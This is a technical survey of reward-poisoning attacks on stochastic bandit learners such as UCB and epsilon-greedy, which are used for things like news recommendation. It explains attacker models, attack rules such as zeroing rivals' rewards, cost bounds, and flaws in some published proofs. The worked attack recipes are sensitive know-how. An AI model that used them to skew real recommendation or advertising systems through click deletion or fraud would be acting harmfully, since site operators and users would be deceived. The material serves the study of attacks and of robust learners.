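# Reward-poisoning attacks on stochastic bandit learners when the attacker does not know the learning algorithm

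## What is a bandit learner, and what can the attacker see and change?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one option from a fixed set in every round and sees a noisy payoff only for that option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler deciding which of several machines to play next. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) trace the subject to Thompson's 1933 work, which was motivated by clinical trials, and the standard version with random payoffs to Robbins in 1952. Websites now use bandit algorithms to place advertisements and recommend articles.

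In a reward-poisoning attack, the attacker alters the payoffs before the bandit learner sees them, so that a poor option looks like the best one and the learner settles on it. The first such attacks required the attacker to know which algorithm the learner ran. Researchers later studied whether attackers could succeed without that knowledge, and how much more they would then have to alter the payoffs.

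### The learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) both illustrate the problem with a news site that has $K$ articles and shows one to each visitor. Each article is an arm, showing it is pulling that arm, and each visit is a round. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The total number of rounds, $T$, is the horizon.

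Each arm $i$ has a mean reward $\mu_i$, which for an article is the share of visitors who would click on it. The learner does not know these means. When it pulls arm $I_t$ in round $t$, the world produces the reward

$$r_t^0 = \mu_{I_t} + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is noise with mean zero and the superscript 0 marks a reward that nobody has altered yet. This is what makes the bandit stochastic: each arm has one fixed distribution of rewards, and every pull draws from it afresh.

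The noise $\eta_t$ is usually assumed to be $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda \eta_t}] \le e^{\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. Rewards between 0 and 1, such as clicks, satisfy this with $\sigma = 1/2$. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that the average of $n$ rewards from one arm differs from the true mean by $x$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-nx^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Both the learner and the attacker rely on how quickly these averages become accurate.

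Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the expected true reward that the learner loses by not always pulling the best arm. Write $\mu^*$ for the highest mean, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap between the best arm and arm $i$, and $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the learner pulls arm $i$ in $T$ rounds. Then

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{I_t}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

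(Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this the pseudo-regret. Papers on attacks often use the letter $\Delta_i$ for a different gap, the one between arm $i$ and the arm that the attacker wants to promote.)

A site that showed articles at random would have regret proportional to $T$, or linear regret. Good algorithms have regret of order $\log T$, written $O(\log T)$. The second form of the formula turns this into a statement about pulls. No term in the sum is negative, so if the whole sum is at most $C_0 \log T$ for some constant $C_0$, each single term is too, and therefore

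$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)] \le \frac{C_0}{\Delta_i}\log T$$

for every suboptimal arm. For UCB, one of the algorithms below, the true number also grows this fast, so "about $\log T$ pulls" is a fair description and more than a ceiling.

Suppose the site has two articles, and 30% of visitors would click on the first and 20% on the second. The regret bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for UCB then implies that the site shows the worse article at most about 12,500 times on average in the first million visits. A second million visits raises this limit by only about 620. The constant in front of the logarithm can be large when two arms have similar average rewards, but the bound grows very slowly with the number of visits.

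### Three standard algorithms

A learner that always pulled the arm with the best record so far could get stuck on a bad arm after a few unlucky draws. The three algorithms studied most in the attack literature therefore exploit that record but also explore other arms. Let $\hat\mu_i(t)$ be the average reward the learner has received from arm $i$ up to round $t$.

Epsilon-greedy pulls each arm once and then follows the rule

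$$I_t = \begin{cases} \text{an arm drawn uniformly at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon_t,\\ \arg\max_i \hat\mu_i(t-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A common choice is $\varepsilon_t = \min\{1, cK/t\}$ for a constant $c$. Summing these probabilities gives roughly $cK\log T$ exploration rounds, or $c\log T$ for each arm. These forced exploration pulls do not depend on the rewards, so an attacker who controls only rewards cannot cause or prevent them.

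UCB, short for upper confidence bound, has no random step. After one pull of each arm it gives every arm $i$ the score

$$\hat\mu_i(t-1) + \frac{3\sigma\sqrt{\log t}}{\sqrt{N_i(t-1)}}$$

and pulls the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for ignorance. It shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly while the learner leaves the arm alone, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try. On the news site, with $\sigma = 1/2$, an article with 100 displays has a bonus of about 0.46 at visit 10,000. If it still has only 100 displays at visit 1,000,000, the bonus has risen to about 0.56. This is the version that Jun and colleagues attack, and Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, still use the same formula. The constant varies elsewhere: Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*,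 take $\sqrt{8\log t/N_i(t-1)}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, a bonus nearly twice as wide.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible mean reward, given the rewards so far. In every round it draws one value at random from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It explores because an arm with few pulls has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw by luck. This almost never happens with an arm that has many pulls and a poor average.

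All three rules depend only on each arm's average reward and number of pulls. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021) call such algorithms mean-based in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. Reward poisoning can falsify the averages but not the counts, because the learner counts its own pulls.

### The attack, round by round

The attacker sits between the environment and the learner. Most later work adopts the protocol of Jun and colleagues, in which each round runs as follows.

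1. The learner pulls an arm $I_t$.
2. The world draws the reward $r_t^0$.
3. The attacker sees both $I_t$ and $r_t^0$ and chooses an alteration $\alpha_t$.
4. The learner receives $r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$.
5. The learner updates its record as if $r_t$ were genuine.

The attacker sets $\alpha_t = 0$ to leave a round's reward unchanged. Liu and Shroff add the alteration to the reward where Jun and colleagues subtract it, but this is only a difference in sign convention.

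Rangi and colleagues describe this as a man-in-the-middle attack. Jun and colleagues place it inside large recommendation systems, where separate components select the article, collect the click and update the policy. Someone with access to the process that joins clicks to articles, or to the channel that carries the joined records onward, would see exactly what step 3 requires. Outsiders can mount a similar but less precise attack. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly loads a rival's advertisement without clicking on it, so that the advertisement seems unpopular.

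The effect on the learner's record is simple arithmetic. If $\hat\mu_i^0(t)$ is the average that arm $i$ would have had without interference, the learner instead holds

$$\hat\mu_i(t) = \hat\mu_i^0(t) - \frac{1}{N_i(t)}\sum_{s \le t:\, I_s = i}\alpha_s.$$

To lower an arm's average by $x$, the attacker must make alterations that add up to $x$ times the number of pulls. To make an article with a 30% click rate look like one with a 20% click rate, the attacker has to remove 100 clicks if the article has been displayed 1,000 times, but only one if it has been displayed 10 times. Lowering the average of a rarely pulled arm therefore takes little alteration, which is why a total alteration of order $\log T$ can be enough to control a learner.

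The attack cost is the sum of the absolute alterations, $\sum_{t=1}^T |\alpha_t|$, and an attack budget $C$ is an upper limit on that sum. Xu and colleagues instead count the altered rounds, and Zeng and colleagues, whose attacker plants fake records before the learner starts, count the fake records. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no single alteration can exceed 1, so the attack cost never exceeds the number of altered rounds. The basic model lets the attacker report any number, although on a real news site an attacker could only delete or invent clicks.

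### When an attack counts as successful

Jun and colleagues fix a target arm, a suboptimal arm that the attacker wants the learner to pull. Their attack succeeds if the learner pulls this arm $T - o(T)$ times, either in expectation or with high probability. Here $o(T)$ is a quantity that grows more slowly than $T$, so the fraction of rounds in which the learner pulls any other arm goes to zero as $T$ grows. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) uses the same criterion.

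Rangi and colleagues use a weaker criterion, under which an attack succeeds if it forces linear regret, written $\Omega(T)$, which means at least some fixed fraction of $T$. Any attack that meets the target-arm criterion also meets this one, because every pull of the target adds the gap between the best arm and the target to the learner's regret. The converse is false, since a learner that pulls the target in half its rounds, or switches among several bad arms, has linear regret without settling on the target. A theorem about one criterion therefore does not automatically carry over to the other. A lower bound on how much poisoning it takes to force linear regret is the stronger kind, because it also applies to attacks that meet the target-arm criterion.

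Both criteria need a limit on how much the attacker changes the rewards, since an attacker free to rewrite every reward could always succeed. In the interesting attacks, the total change is sublinear in $T$, written $o(T)$.

Regret under attack is normally calculated from the true rewards, because the site loses real readers whatever its logs show. Lykouris and colleagues calculate it from the altered rewards instead. The two regret values differ by at most twice the corruption as they measure it, so when corruption is sublinear, the choice does not affect whether regret is linear.

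### Three kinds of knowledge

"Knowing" or "not knowing" the system can refer to at least three things: the mean rewards of the arms, the algorithm the learner runs, and the arm the learner has just pulled. An attacker can know any of these without knowing the others.

The attack would be easy if the attacker knew each arm's mean reward. Jun and colleagues describe an oracle attack that subtracts just enough from the rewards of every non-target arm to push its mean below the target's. The learner then effectively faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target arm is best, and any competent algorithm finds it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. The attacks that Jun and colleagues actually propose estimate the means from the observed rewards, but they tailor each alteration to epsilon-greedy or to UCB. Such attacks are called algorithm-specific, or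 white-box. Liu and Shroff's attack requires knowledge of neither the means nor the algorithm, and is called victim-agnostic, or black-box.

| Attack | Knows the means? | Knows the algorithm? | Sees the arm just pulled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle attack of Jun and colleagues | Yes | No need | Yes |
| Attacks of Jun and colleagues on epsilon-greedy and UCB | No, estimates them | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive attack of Liu and Shroff | No, estimates them | No | Yes |
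| Observation-free attack of Xu and colleagues | Yes, or estimates them | Yes | No |

The third row is the standard black-box setting. The attacker sees both the arm and its true reward in every round, and only the algorithm is hidden. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the noise level $\sigma$, the number of arms, and that the learner is competent. Liu and Shroff assume that the learner's clean regret, the regret it guarantees when nobody attacks, is $O(\log T)$. Without an assumption like this, no attack could be guaranteed to work, because a learner that ignored its rewards would be unaffected by poisoning.

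Papers use "black-box" for attackers that can see and change different things. *Learning to Attack* (2026) studies a related problem in which the learner sees features of each option before choosing. Its attacker is also called black-box, but it sees the pulled arm and not the rewards, and it alters the features. A result about "black-box attacks" in one paper may therefore not apply to those in another.

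### Strong and weak attackers

The last column of the table separates strong attackers from weak ones, a distinction made throughout the literature. A strong attacker sees which arm the learner pulled before deciding how to alter the reward, while a weak attacker must choose the alterations for all arms before the learner picks one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) makes the same distinction.

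"Weak" refers only to this timing. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the weak attacker sees the learner's earlier choices, the probability that the learner now gives to each arm, and the rewards that all $K$ arms would have produced in the current round. A strong attacker usually sees fewer of these rewards. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) likewise lets the attacker's changes depend on everything except the learner's choice in the same round.

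The measure of an attack's size depends on when the attacker acts. A strong attacker acts after the learner chooses an arm, so only the change to the reward the learner receives counts. A weak attacker acts before the choice, so each round counts the largest change it prepared for any arm, even if the learner pulls a different one. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that a guarantee against strong attackers is equivalent to a guarantee under the first measure, and a guarantee against weak attackers is equivalent to one under the second.

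A weak attacker may have to change rewards by a much larger total than a strong attacker to carry out the same plan. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who lowers the best arm's reward whenever the learner tries it. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the best article's reward, and a randomised learner, seeing the lowered rewards, would show that article in 12,000 of a million visits. A strong attacker subtracts 0.2 in those visits only, a total of 2,400. A weak attacker does not know which visits they will be, so it has to subtract 0.2 from the article's reward in every visit, a total of 200,000. Randomised choice therefore gives some protection against weak attackers, and several of the algorithms with proven guarantees against limited budgets depend on it. It does not give this protection against a strong attacker,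 who acts after seeing which article the learner has chosen.

The distinction between weak and strong attackers disappears when the learner is deterministic and the weak attacker knows its algorithm and history. UCB with a fixed rule for breaking ties has no random step, so its past rewards determine its next pull. A weak attacker can therefore work out that pull in advance, prepare an alteration for that arm alone, and change the rewards by exactly as much as a strong attacker would. Xu and colleagues make this point about bandits. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) makes it about online learning in general, where access to the learner's random draws doesn't help an attacker if the learner is deterministic.

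This argument holds only if the weak attacker knows the algorithm or the protocol reveals the learner's choice probabilities, as the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues does. Otherwise, a weak attacker can't predict even UCB's pulls, because it must act before seeing them. The standard black-box attacker doesn't need to predict the pull because it is strong, meaning it sees the pull before changing the reward.

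Papers also name these attackers differently. Wang and colleagues call the weak attacker "medium" and keep "weak" for one who ignores the learner's behaviour. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) includes full knowledge of the algorithm in its definition of a strong attacker. It mistakenly lists Liu and Shroff's attacker as weak, even though that attacker sees which arm was pulled before altering anything.

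### The confidence radius

An attacker who does not know the means has to estimate them while the attack is under way, and needs to know how far off the estimates might be. Jun and colleagues supply the tool that nearly all later attacks reuse. For an arm with $n$ pulls so far, the confidence radius is

$$\beta(n) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\left(\frac{K\,(\pi n)^2}{3\delta}\right)},$$

where $\delta$ is a probability of failure that the attacker is willing to accept. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of the unaltered rewards of every arm stays within $\beta(N_i(t))$ of that arm's true mean, in all rounds at once.

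Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average of $n$ rewards from one arm is off by at least a given amount. Setting this bound to $6\delta/(\pi^2 K n^2)$ and solving for the amount gives $\beta(n)$. The constants are chosen so that the bounds for every $n$ and all $K$ arms add up to exactly $\delta$, since the sum of $1/n^2$ over all positive whole numbers is $\pi^2/6$.

For three articles, with $\sigma = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 1.6 after a single display, which is too wide to give any information about a click rate between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.27 after 100 displays and to 0.034 after 10,000. It shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the guarantee covers all rounds together.

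The guarantee applies to unaltered rewards, which only the attacker sees during an attack. The site computes its averages from poisoned rewards, so its confidence intervals may not contain the true means, while the attacker's remain valid. The guarantee also holds for every possible number of pulls, regardless of how the learner chooses arms. An attacker can therefore use the same radius against epsilon-greedy, UCB, Thompson sampling or an algorithm it doesn't know.

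## How can an attacker steer a learner whose algorithm it does not know?

An attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm can rely on any competent algorithm to settle on the arm that seems to have the highest average reward.

The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the target arm. The gap between arm $i$ and the target is $g_i = \mu_i - \mu_\dagger$, which is positive when arm $i$ is truly better. The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

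### The oracle attack

In Jun and colleagues' oracle attack, the attacker, who knows every mean, picks a margin $\xi > 0$ and subtracts

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} [\,g_{I_t} + \xi\,]_+ & \text{if } I_t \neq \dagger,\\ 0 & \text{if } I_t = \dagger.\end{cases}$$

Every non-target arm whose true mean was above $\mu_\dagger - \xi$ now has a mean of exactly $\mu_\dagger - \xi$, and the other arms keep their true means. Each arm still has one fixed distribution, and the target now has the highest mean by at least $\xi$.

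The proof that this works is short. A learner with $O(\log T)$ regret on every stochastic bandit problem also has it on the altered one, so it pulls each non-target arm at most $C_i \log T$ times on average, for some constant $C_i$. The target gets all the remaining rounds, which is $T - o(T)$. The alteration is the same at every pull of a given arm, so the expected attack cost is

$$\sum_{i \neq \dagger} [\,g_i + \xi\,]_+ \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)] = O\Big(\sum_{i\neq\dagger} [\,g_i+\xi\,]_+ \log T\Big).$$

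In the earlier example of a news site with two articles, one has a 30% click rate and the other 20%. Suppose the attacker wants to promote the second. With a margin of 0.1, it subtracts 0.2 from each reward of the better article, whose click rate then looks like 10%. The gap is still 0.1 but now favors the worse article, so the earlier bound for UCB applies with the articles swapped. In the first million visits, the site shows the better article at most about 12,500 times on average, so the expected attack cost is at most about 2,500.

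The attacker could also have left the better article alone and added 0.2 to each reward of the target, making its click rate appear to be 40%. The learner would settle on it just as reliably, but the attacker would have to alter a reward every time the site showed the target, which is at least 987,500 times. The expected total change to the rewards would be nearly 200,000. Jun and colleagues explain in a footnote that a successful attack makes the learner pull the target in almost every round, so raising the target's rewards requires a total change proportional to $T$. Lowering the other arms' rewards requires changes only when the learner pulls those arms, and the attack itself makes those pulls rare. The attacker also cannot raise the target's rewards for a while and then stop, because genuine rewards would dilute the false ones and the target's average would sink back towards its true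 mean.

A larger margin $\xi$ makes each alteration larger, but against UCB it also makes alterations less frequent, since the number of pulls of a non-target arm falls roughly as $\log T/\xi^2$. The second effect is stronger. For a learner like UCB and a known horizon, Jun and colleagues calculate that the best margin grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$ and reduces the total alteration to order $K\sqrt{\log T}$. Against epsilon-greedy, a large margin mostly makes alterations larger without making them less frequent, because forced exploration produces about $c\log T$ pulls of each arm whatever the rewards are. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can't tell which case applies.

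### The constant attack

An attacker that doesn't know the arms' mean rewards can most simply subtract the same amount $A$ from every non-target reward. For a learner with logarithmic regret, Jun and colleagues state that this succeeds if and only if $A > \max_i g_i$, and that its expected cost is then $O(A \log T)$. If $A$ is too small, some other arm still has a higher mean reward than the target after the subtraction, and the learner settles on that arm. The attacker then subtracts $A$ in almost every round without steering the learner to the target.

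Simulations of both cases used two arms with means of 1 and 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10,000 rounds. With $A = 1.2$, the learner pulled the target arm in nearly every round. With $A = 0.8$, the attack failed because the better arm still had an apparent mean of 0.2, above the target's mean of 0.

Liu and Shroff allow a separate constant $C_i$ for each arm. They state in Proposition 4 that the attack succeeds if and only if $C_i > [g_i]_+$ for every non-target arm. The "only if" half is slightly too strict, because $C_i = 0$ is enough for an arm that is already worse than the target. The correct condition is $\mu_i - C_i < \mu_\dagger$ for every $i \neq \dagger$. If the two sides are equal, arm $i$ and the target are tied, and the attacker has no assurance of success because a regret guarantee permits any division of pulls between tied arms.

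The attacker therefore needs an upper bound on the gaps. If it knows that the means lie between 0 and 1, it can use 1 as the bound and subtract 1.01, provided the learner accepts rewards far below 0. In general, though, the attacker has to guess a bound, and a safe guess may be much larger than necessary.

### ACE: estimating the gap during the attack

Liu and Shroff replace the guess with an estimate that the attacker updates as rewards come in. They call the result adaptive attack by constant estimation, or ACE. As before, $\hat\mu^0_i(t)$ is the average of arm $i$'s unaltered rewards and $\beta$ is the confidence radius. When the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker subtracts

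$$\alpha_t = \big[\,\hat\mu^0_i(t) - \hat\mu^0_\dagger(t) + \beta(N_i(t)) + \beta(N_\dagger(t))\,\big]_+ .$$

When the learner pulls the target, the attacker does nothing. The first two terms estimate the gap, and the two radii allow for error in the estimate. The formula does not involve the learner's algorithm, but it requires at least one pull of the target, since before that there is no average to compare with. An attacker could wait, as Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB does for the first $K$ rounds.

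The alteration always exceeds the true gap, as long as the confidence radii hold, which they do in all rounds at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case $\mu_i < \hat\mu_i^0(t) + \beta(N_i(t))$ and $\mu_\dagger > \hat\mu_\dagger^0(t) - \beta(N_\dagger(t))$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$g_i = \mu_i - \mu_\dagger < \hat\mu^0_i(t) - \hat\mu^0_\dagger(t) + \beta(N_i(t)) + \beta(N_\dagger(t)).$$

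Using each radius in the other direction bounds the alteration from above:

$$\alpha_t < [g_i]_+ + 2\beta(N_i(t)) + 2\beta(N_\dagger(t)) \le [g_i]_+ + 4\beta(1).$$

The last step holds because $\beta(n)$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Adding up over all rounds, the attack cost is at most $\sum_{i\neq\dagger}([g_i]_+ + 4\beta(1))\,N_i(T)$.

Theorem 4 of Liu and Shroff combines these facts. Take $\delta < 1/2$ and suppose that, when nobody attacks, the learner's regret is $O(\log T)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, according to the theorem, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the learner pulls the target $T - o(T)$ times and the cost satisfies

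$$\sum_{t=1}^T |\alpha_t| \le O\Big(\sum_{i\neq\dagger}\big([g_i]_+ + 4\beta(1)\big)\log T\Big).$$

This is the oracle attack's cost plus a term for the noise.

As an example, one of Liu and Shroff's simulations uses two arms with means 1 and 0, where the second arm is the target, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the averages equal the true means, so the gap estimate is exactly 1.

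| Pulls of the better arm | Pulls of the target | Sum of the two radii | Alteration | Average reward the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 + 0.31 | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.14 + 0.02 | 1.16 | −0.16 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.053 + 0.002 | 1.06 | −0.06 |

To be safe, the attacker at first subtracts about 60% more than the gap requires, and this excess shrinks as its estimates improve. The early alterations are still smaller than the theorem's upper limit on a single alteration, $1 + 4\beta(1)$, which is about 2.25.

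### Where ACE's proof breaks

The table also shows the weak point of the proof. Because every alteration exceeds the gap, Liu and Shroff conclude "by the same argument" as for the constant attack that the learner pulls each non-target arm $O(\log T)$ times. That argument relied on the learner's regret guarantee, which covers problems where each arm has one fixed reward distribution. A constant shift keeps each distribution fixed, but ACE's shift depends on how often the learner has pulled each arm and on the rewards so far, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In the table, the same arm's reward is −0.62 on its first pull and −0.06 on its hundredth.

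This could have been a technicality, with the theorem true and only its proof incomplete. A rough calculation for UCB suggests that it is more serious. Suppose that both arms always pay exactly their means, so that there is no noise to keep track of, while the attacker still uses a positive $\sigma$ in its radii. After $n$ pulls of the better arm, the learner's average for it is below the target's by the average of the margins that the attacker has added so far. Since $\beta(k)$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, the average of $\beta(1), \dots, \beta(n)$ is about $2\beta(n)$, which for large $n$ is close to

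$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}.$$

The target's radii add little once the target has far more pulls. UCB gives the better arm a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$, so it keeps returning to that arm as long as

$$3\sqrt{\log t} > 4\sqrt{\log n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n < t^{9/16}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{n}$ cancels because the margin and the bonus shrink at the same rate, so UCB stops choosing the better arm only when $n$ reaches a fixed power of $t$. The number of pulls of the better arm and the attack cost both grow roughly as $T^{9/16}$. This is sublinear, so the attack succeeds, but it is far more than $\log T$. It fits Liu and Shroff's simulations, in which ACE had a much higher attack cost against UCB than the attack that Jun and colleagues designed for UCB.

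With the wider bonus that Rangi and colleagues use, ACE should miss its target altogether. For $\sigma = 1/2$, their $\sqrt{8\log t/n}$ is about $5.7\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$, which is larger than the margin however large $n$ becomes. Let $m$ be the number of pulls of the target. If both counts grow in proportion to $t$, the two UCB scores balance when

$$\sqrt{8}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right) = 2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

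where the left side is the difference between the bonuses, the right side is the accumulated margin, and a common factor $\sqrt{\log t}$ has dropped out. The solution is $m \approx 34n$. In the long run this learner would pull the better arm in about one round in 35, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time. The learner does badly, but the target doesn't get $T - o(T)$ pulls and the cost is linear in $T$, although this version of UCB has logarithmic clean regret. On this calculation, both conclusions of Theorem 4 are false for it.

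The underlying problem is that ACE has no fixed margin. The oracle attack always keeps the other arms at least $\xi$ below the target. ACE's alterations are always larger than the gap, but the excess shrinks to zero, so the altered problem approaches a tie, where even the constant attack has no guarantee. The obvious fix is to add a constant $\xi > 0$ inside the brackets. UCB then tries a non-target arm again only when that arm's bonus exceeds roughly $\xi$, which limits the arm to order $\sigma^2\log T/\xi^2$ pulls. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB includes such a constant, and they bound the pulls of each non-target arm by $2 + 9\sigma^2\log T/\xi^2$.

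A fixed margin restores the logarithmic attack cost against UCB, but not against every algorithm that has low regret when there is no attack, because the altered rewards still aren't stationary. A general theorem about such attacks needs an assumption about how the learner responds to the data it receives, however those data were generated. Zeng and colleagues assume that the learner is "suppression-bounded". This means that if an arm's average stays below the highest average from round $t$ to the end, then with high probability the learner pulls that arm at most $B$ more times, where $B$ is fixed in advance.

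They list UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy as examples. For UCB, however, the definition is of little use because it sets no minimum gap between the arm's average and the highest average. If two arms' averages differ by only $1/T$, UCB divides its pulls almost equally between them, so $B$ can't be much less than $T/2$. The definition would have to require a fixed gap, which is again a margin.

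### Setting every other reward to zero

Rangi and colleagues avoid the stationarity problem with a cruder attack. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their attacker replaces every non-target reward with 0:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_t^0 & \text{if } I_t = \dagger,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In every round, the attacker sets the reward of every non-target arm to 0 and leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. It doesn't need to know or estimate the means or the noise level. The learner then faces a stationary bandit problem with rewards in the permitted range, so its regret guarantee for the setting without attacks applies directly.

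Their Proposition 1 covers any learner whose clean regret is

$$O\Big(\sum_{i\neq i^*} \frac{(\log T)^a}{\Delta_i^{\,b}}\Big), \qquad a, b \ge 1,$$

where $i^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between it and arm $i$. In the altered problem the target is the best arm, and the gap between it and every other arm is $\mu_\dagger$. The learner's regret in that problem is therefore $O((K-1)(\log T)^a/\mu_\dagger^{\,b})$. Each pull of a non-target arm contributes $\mu_\dagger$ to this regret, so dividing by $\mu_\dagger$ gives the expected number of such pulls:

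$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\neq\dagger}N_i(T)\Big] = O\left(\frac{(K-1)(\log T)^a}{\mu_\dagger^{\,b+1}}\right).$$

The attacker changes at most one reward per pull, by at most 1, so the same expression bounds both the expected number of changes and the expected attack cost. For UCB, $a = b = 1$, and the cost is logarithmic in $T$.

On the news site, the target article has a 20% click rate and the better article has a 30% click rate. If the attacker deletes every click on the better article, it appears to be worse than the target by 0.2. The bound for UCB then limits the better article to about 3,100 displays on average in a million visits, so the attacker deletes at most about 930 clicks on average. The limit for the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1 was 2,500. The cruder attack has a lower limit because its larger margin, 0.2, makes the learner switch away from the better article sooner. It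 is also feasible on a real site, where an attacker can delete a click but can't give it a negative value such as −0.62.

The attack fails if $\mu_\dagger = 0$, which makes the denominator of the bound zero and the bound infinite. Rewards between 0 and 1 that average 0 must all be 0, so after the attack every arm gives a reward of 0 in every round and the learner has no reason to prefer the target. A very small $\mu_\dagger$ causes almost the same problem. For a target with a 1% click rate, the bound for UCB allows 1.2 million displays of the better article, more than the million visits available.

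Zeng and colleagues showed this effect in a bandit problem built from film ratings, where a rating of four stars or more counted as a reward of 1. Their target was a film with only 11 such ratings out of 669, a mean reward of about 0.016. One of the attacks they tried on UCB, Clipped Suppression, intervenes whenever the learner picks another film. Over a million rounds, the learner still picked other films nearly half the time. This follows from UCB's formula. If nine rival films always give a reward of 0, their scores equal the target's when each has been picked about 53,000 times, and those picks together make up 48% of all rounds.

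The rule against raising the target no longer holds when the target is this close to the lower limit, because the attacker can't push the other arms far enough below the target and has to raise it as well. Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who plants fake records and knows that the learner runs UCB. They prove that when the target is close enough to the limit, the most efficient attacks put about two thirds of the fake records on the target.

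Rangi and colleagues acknowledge that setting rewards to zero may pull them down "too much", and in an appendix they offer an alternative based on gaps. Its attacker estimates the gap between the pulled arm and the target much as ACE does, with radii of $\sqrt{2\log t/N_i(t)}$, and subtracts twice the estimate. An arm that is truly better than the target then ends up at or below $\mu_\dagger - g_i$. The gap itself acts as a margin, and unlike ACE's it doesn't vanish. The stated bound on the expected number of alterations, their Proposition 2, is

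$$O\left(\sum_{i\neq\dagger}\frac{(\log T)^a}{|g_i|^{\,b}\,\min_{j\neq\dagger}|g_j|}\right),$$

which depends on the gaps and no longer on the target's mean.

This version brings back the problems that the zero attack had solved. The shift again depends on the history, so the argument from clean regret has the same gap as in ACE. The attack can also push rewards below 0, although the paper's model requires altered rewards to stay between 0 and 1. For example, a visitor who doesn't click yields a reward of 0, and subtracting any positive amount makes it negative.

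The proof also has an arithmetic error. It bounds the probability that the gap estimates fail by $\pi^2(K-1)/6$, which exceeds 1 whenever there are at least two arms, so the bound is uninformative. Summing only over the rounds after the first $K$, where the underlying lemma applies, would bring the bound below 1, but it still wouldn't shrink as $T$ grows. A bound on the expected number of alterations has to account for these failures, because the attacker might then have to alter rewards in a large share of all rounds. Among the attacks covered here that don't require knowing the means, only setting rewards to zero has a sound general proof, and it requires a target arm whose mean is well above 0.

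### Which learners the theorems cover

All these results assume that the learner has low clean regret, and this must hold on the problem the attack creates as well as on the true one. If the learner's guarantee covers only rewards between 0 and 1, an attack that sets rewards to zero stays within that range, but one that produces rewards of −0.62 makes the guarantee inapplicable.

The attack does not require the learner's regret to be logarithmic. If the regret on the altered problem is at most $R$, and the target arm's mean reward there exceeds every other arm's by at least $\xi$, the learner pulls other arms at most $R/\xi$ times on average. A learner whose regret guarantee grows as $\sqrt{T}$ can therefore still be attacked at sublinear cost, though the cost may be of order $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$.

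The theorems don't cover learners with linear clean regret, but these learners can still be attacked. For example, epsilon-greedy with three arms and a constant exploration rate of 10% pulls the two non-target arms in a total of about 6.7% of rounds through exploration alone. No attacker can therefore bring the target to $T - o(T)$ pulls, and keeping the other two arms' average rewards low requires total reward changes proportional to $T$. An attacker who can make those changes still gets the target pulled in about 93% of rounds. Constant exploration also loses the learner reward when there is no attack.

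Some algorithms have regret guarantees that hold for arbitrary reward sequences, even when the arms have no fixed reward distributions. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that an attacker can make such an algorithm pull the target arm $T - o(T)$ times while changing the rewards by a total of $o(T)$.

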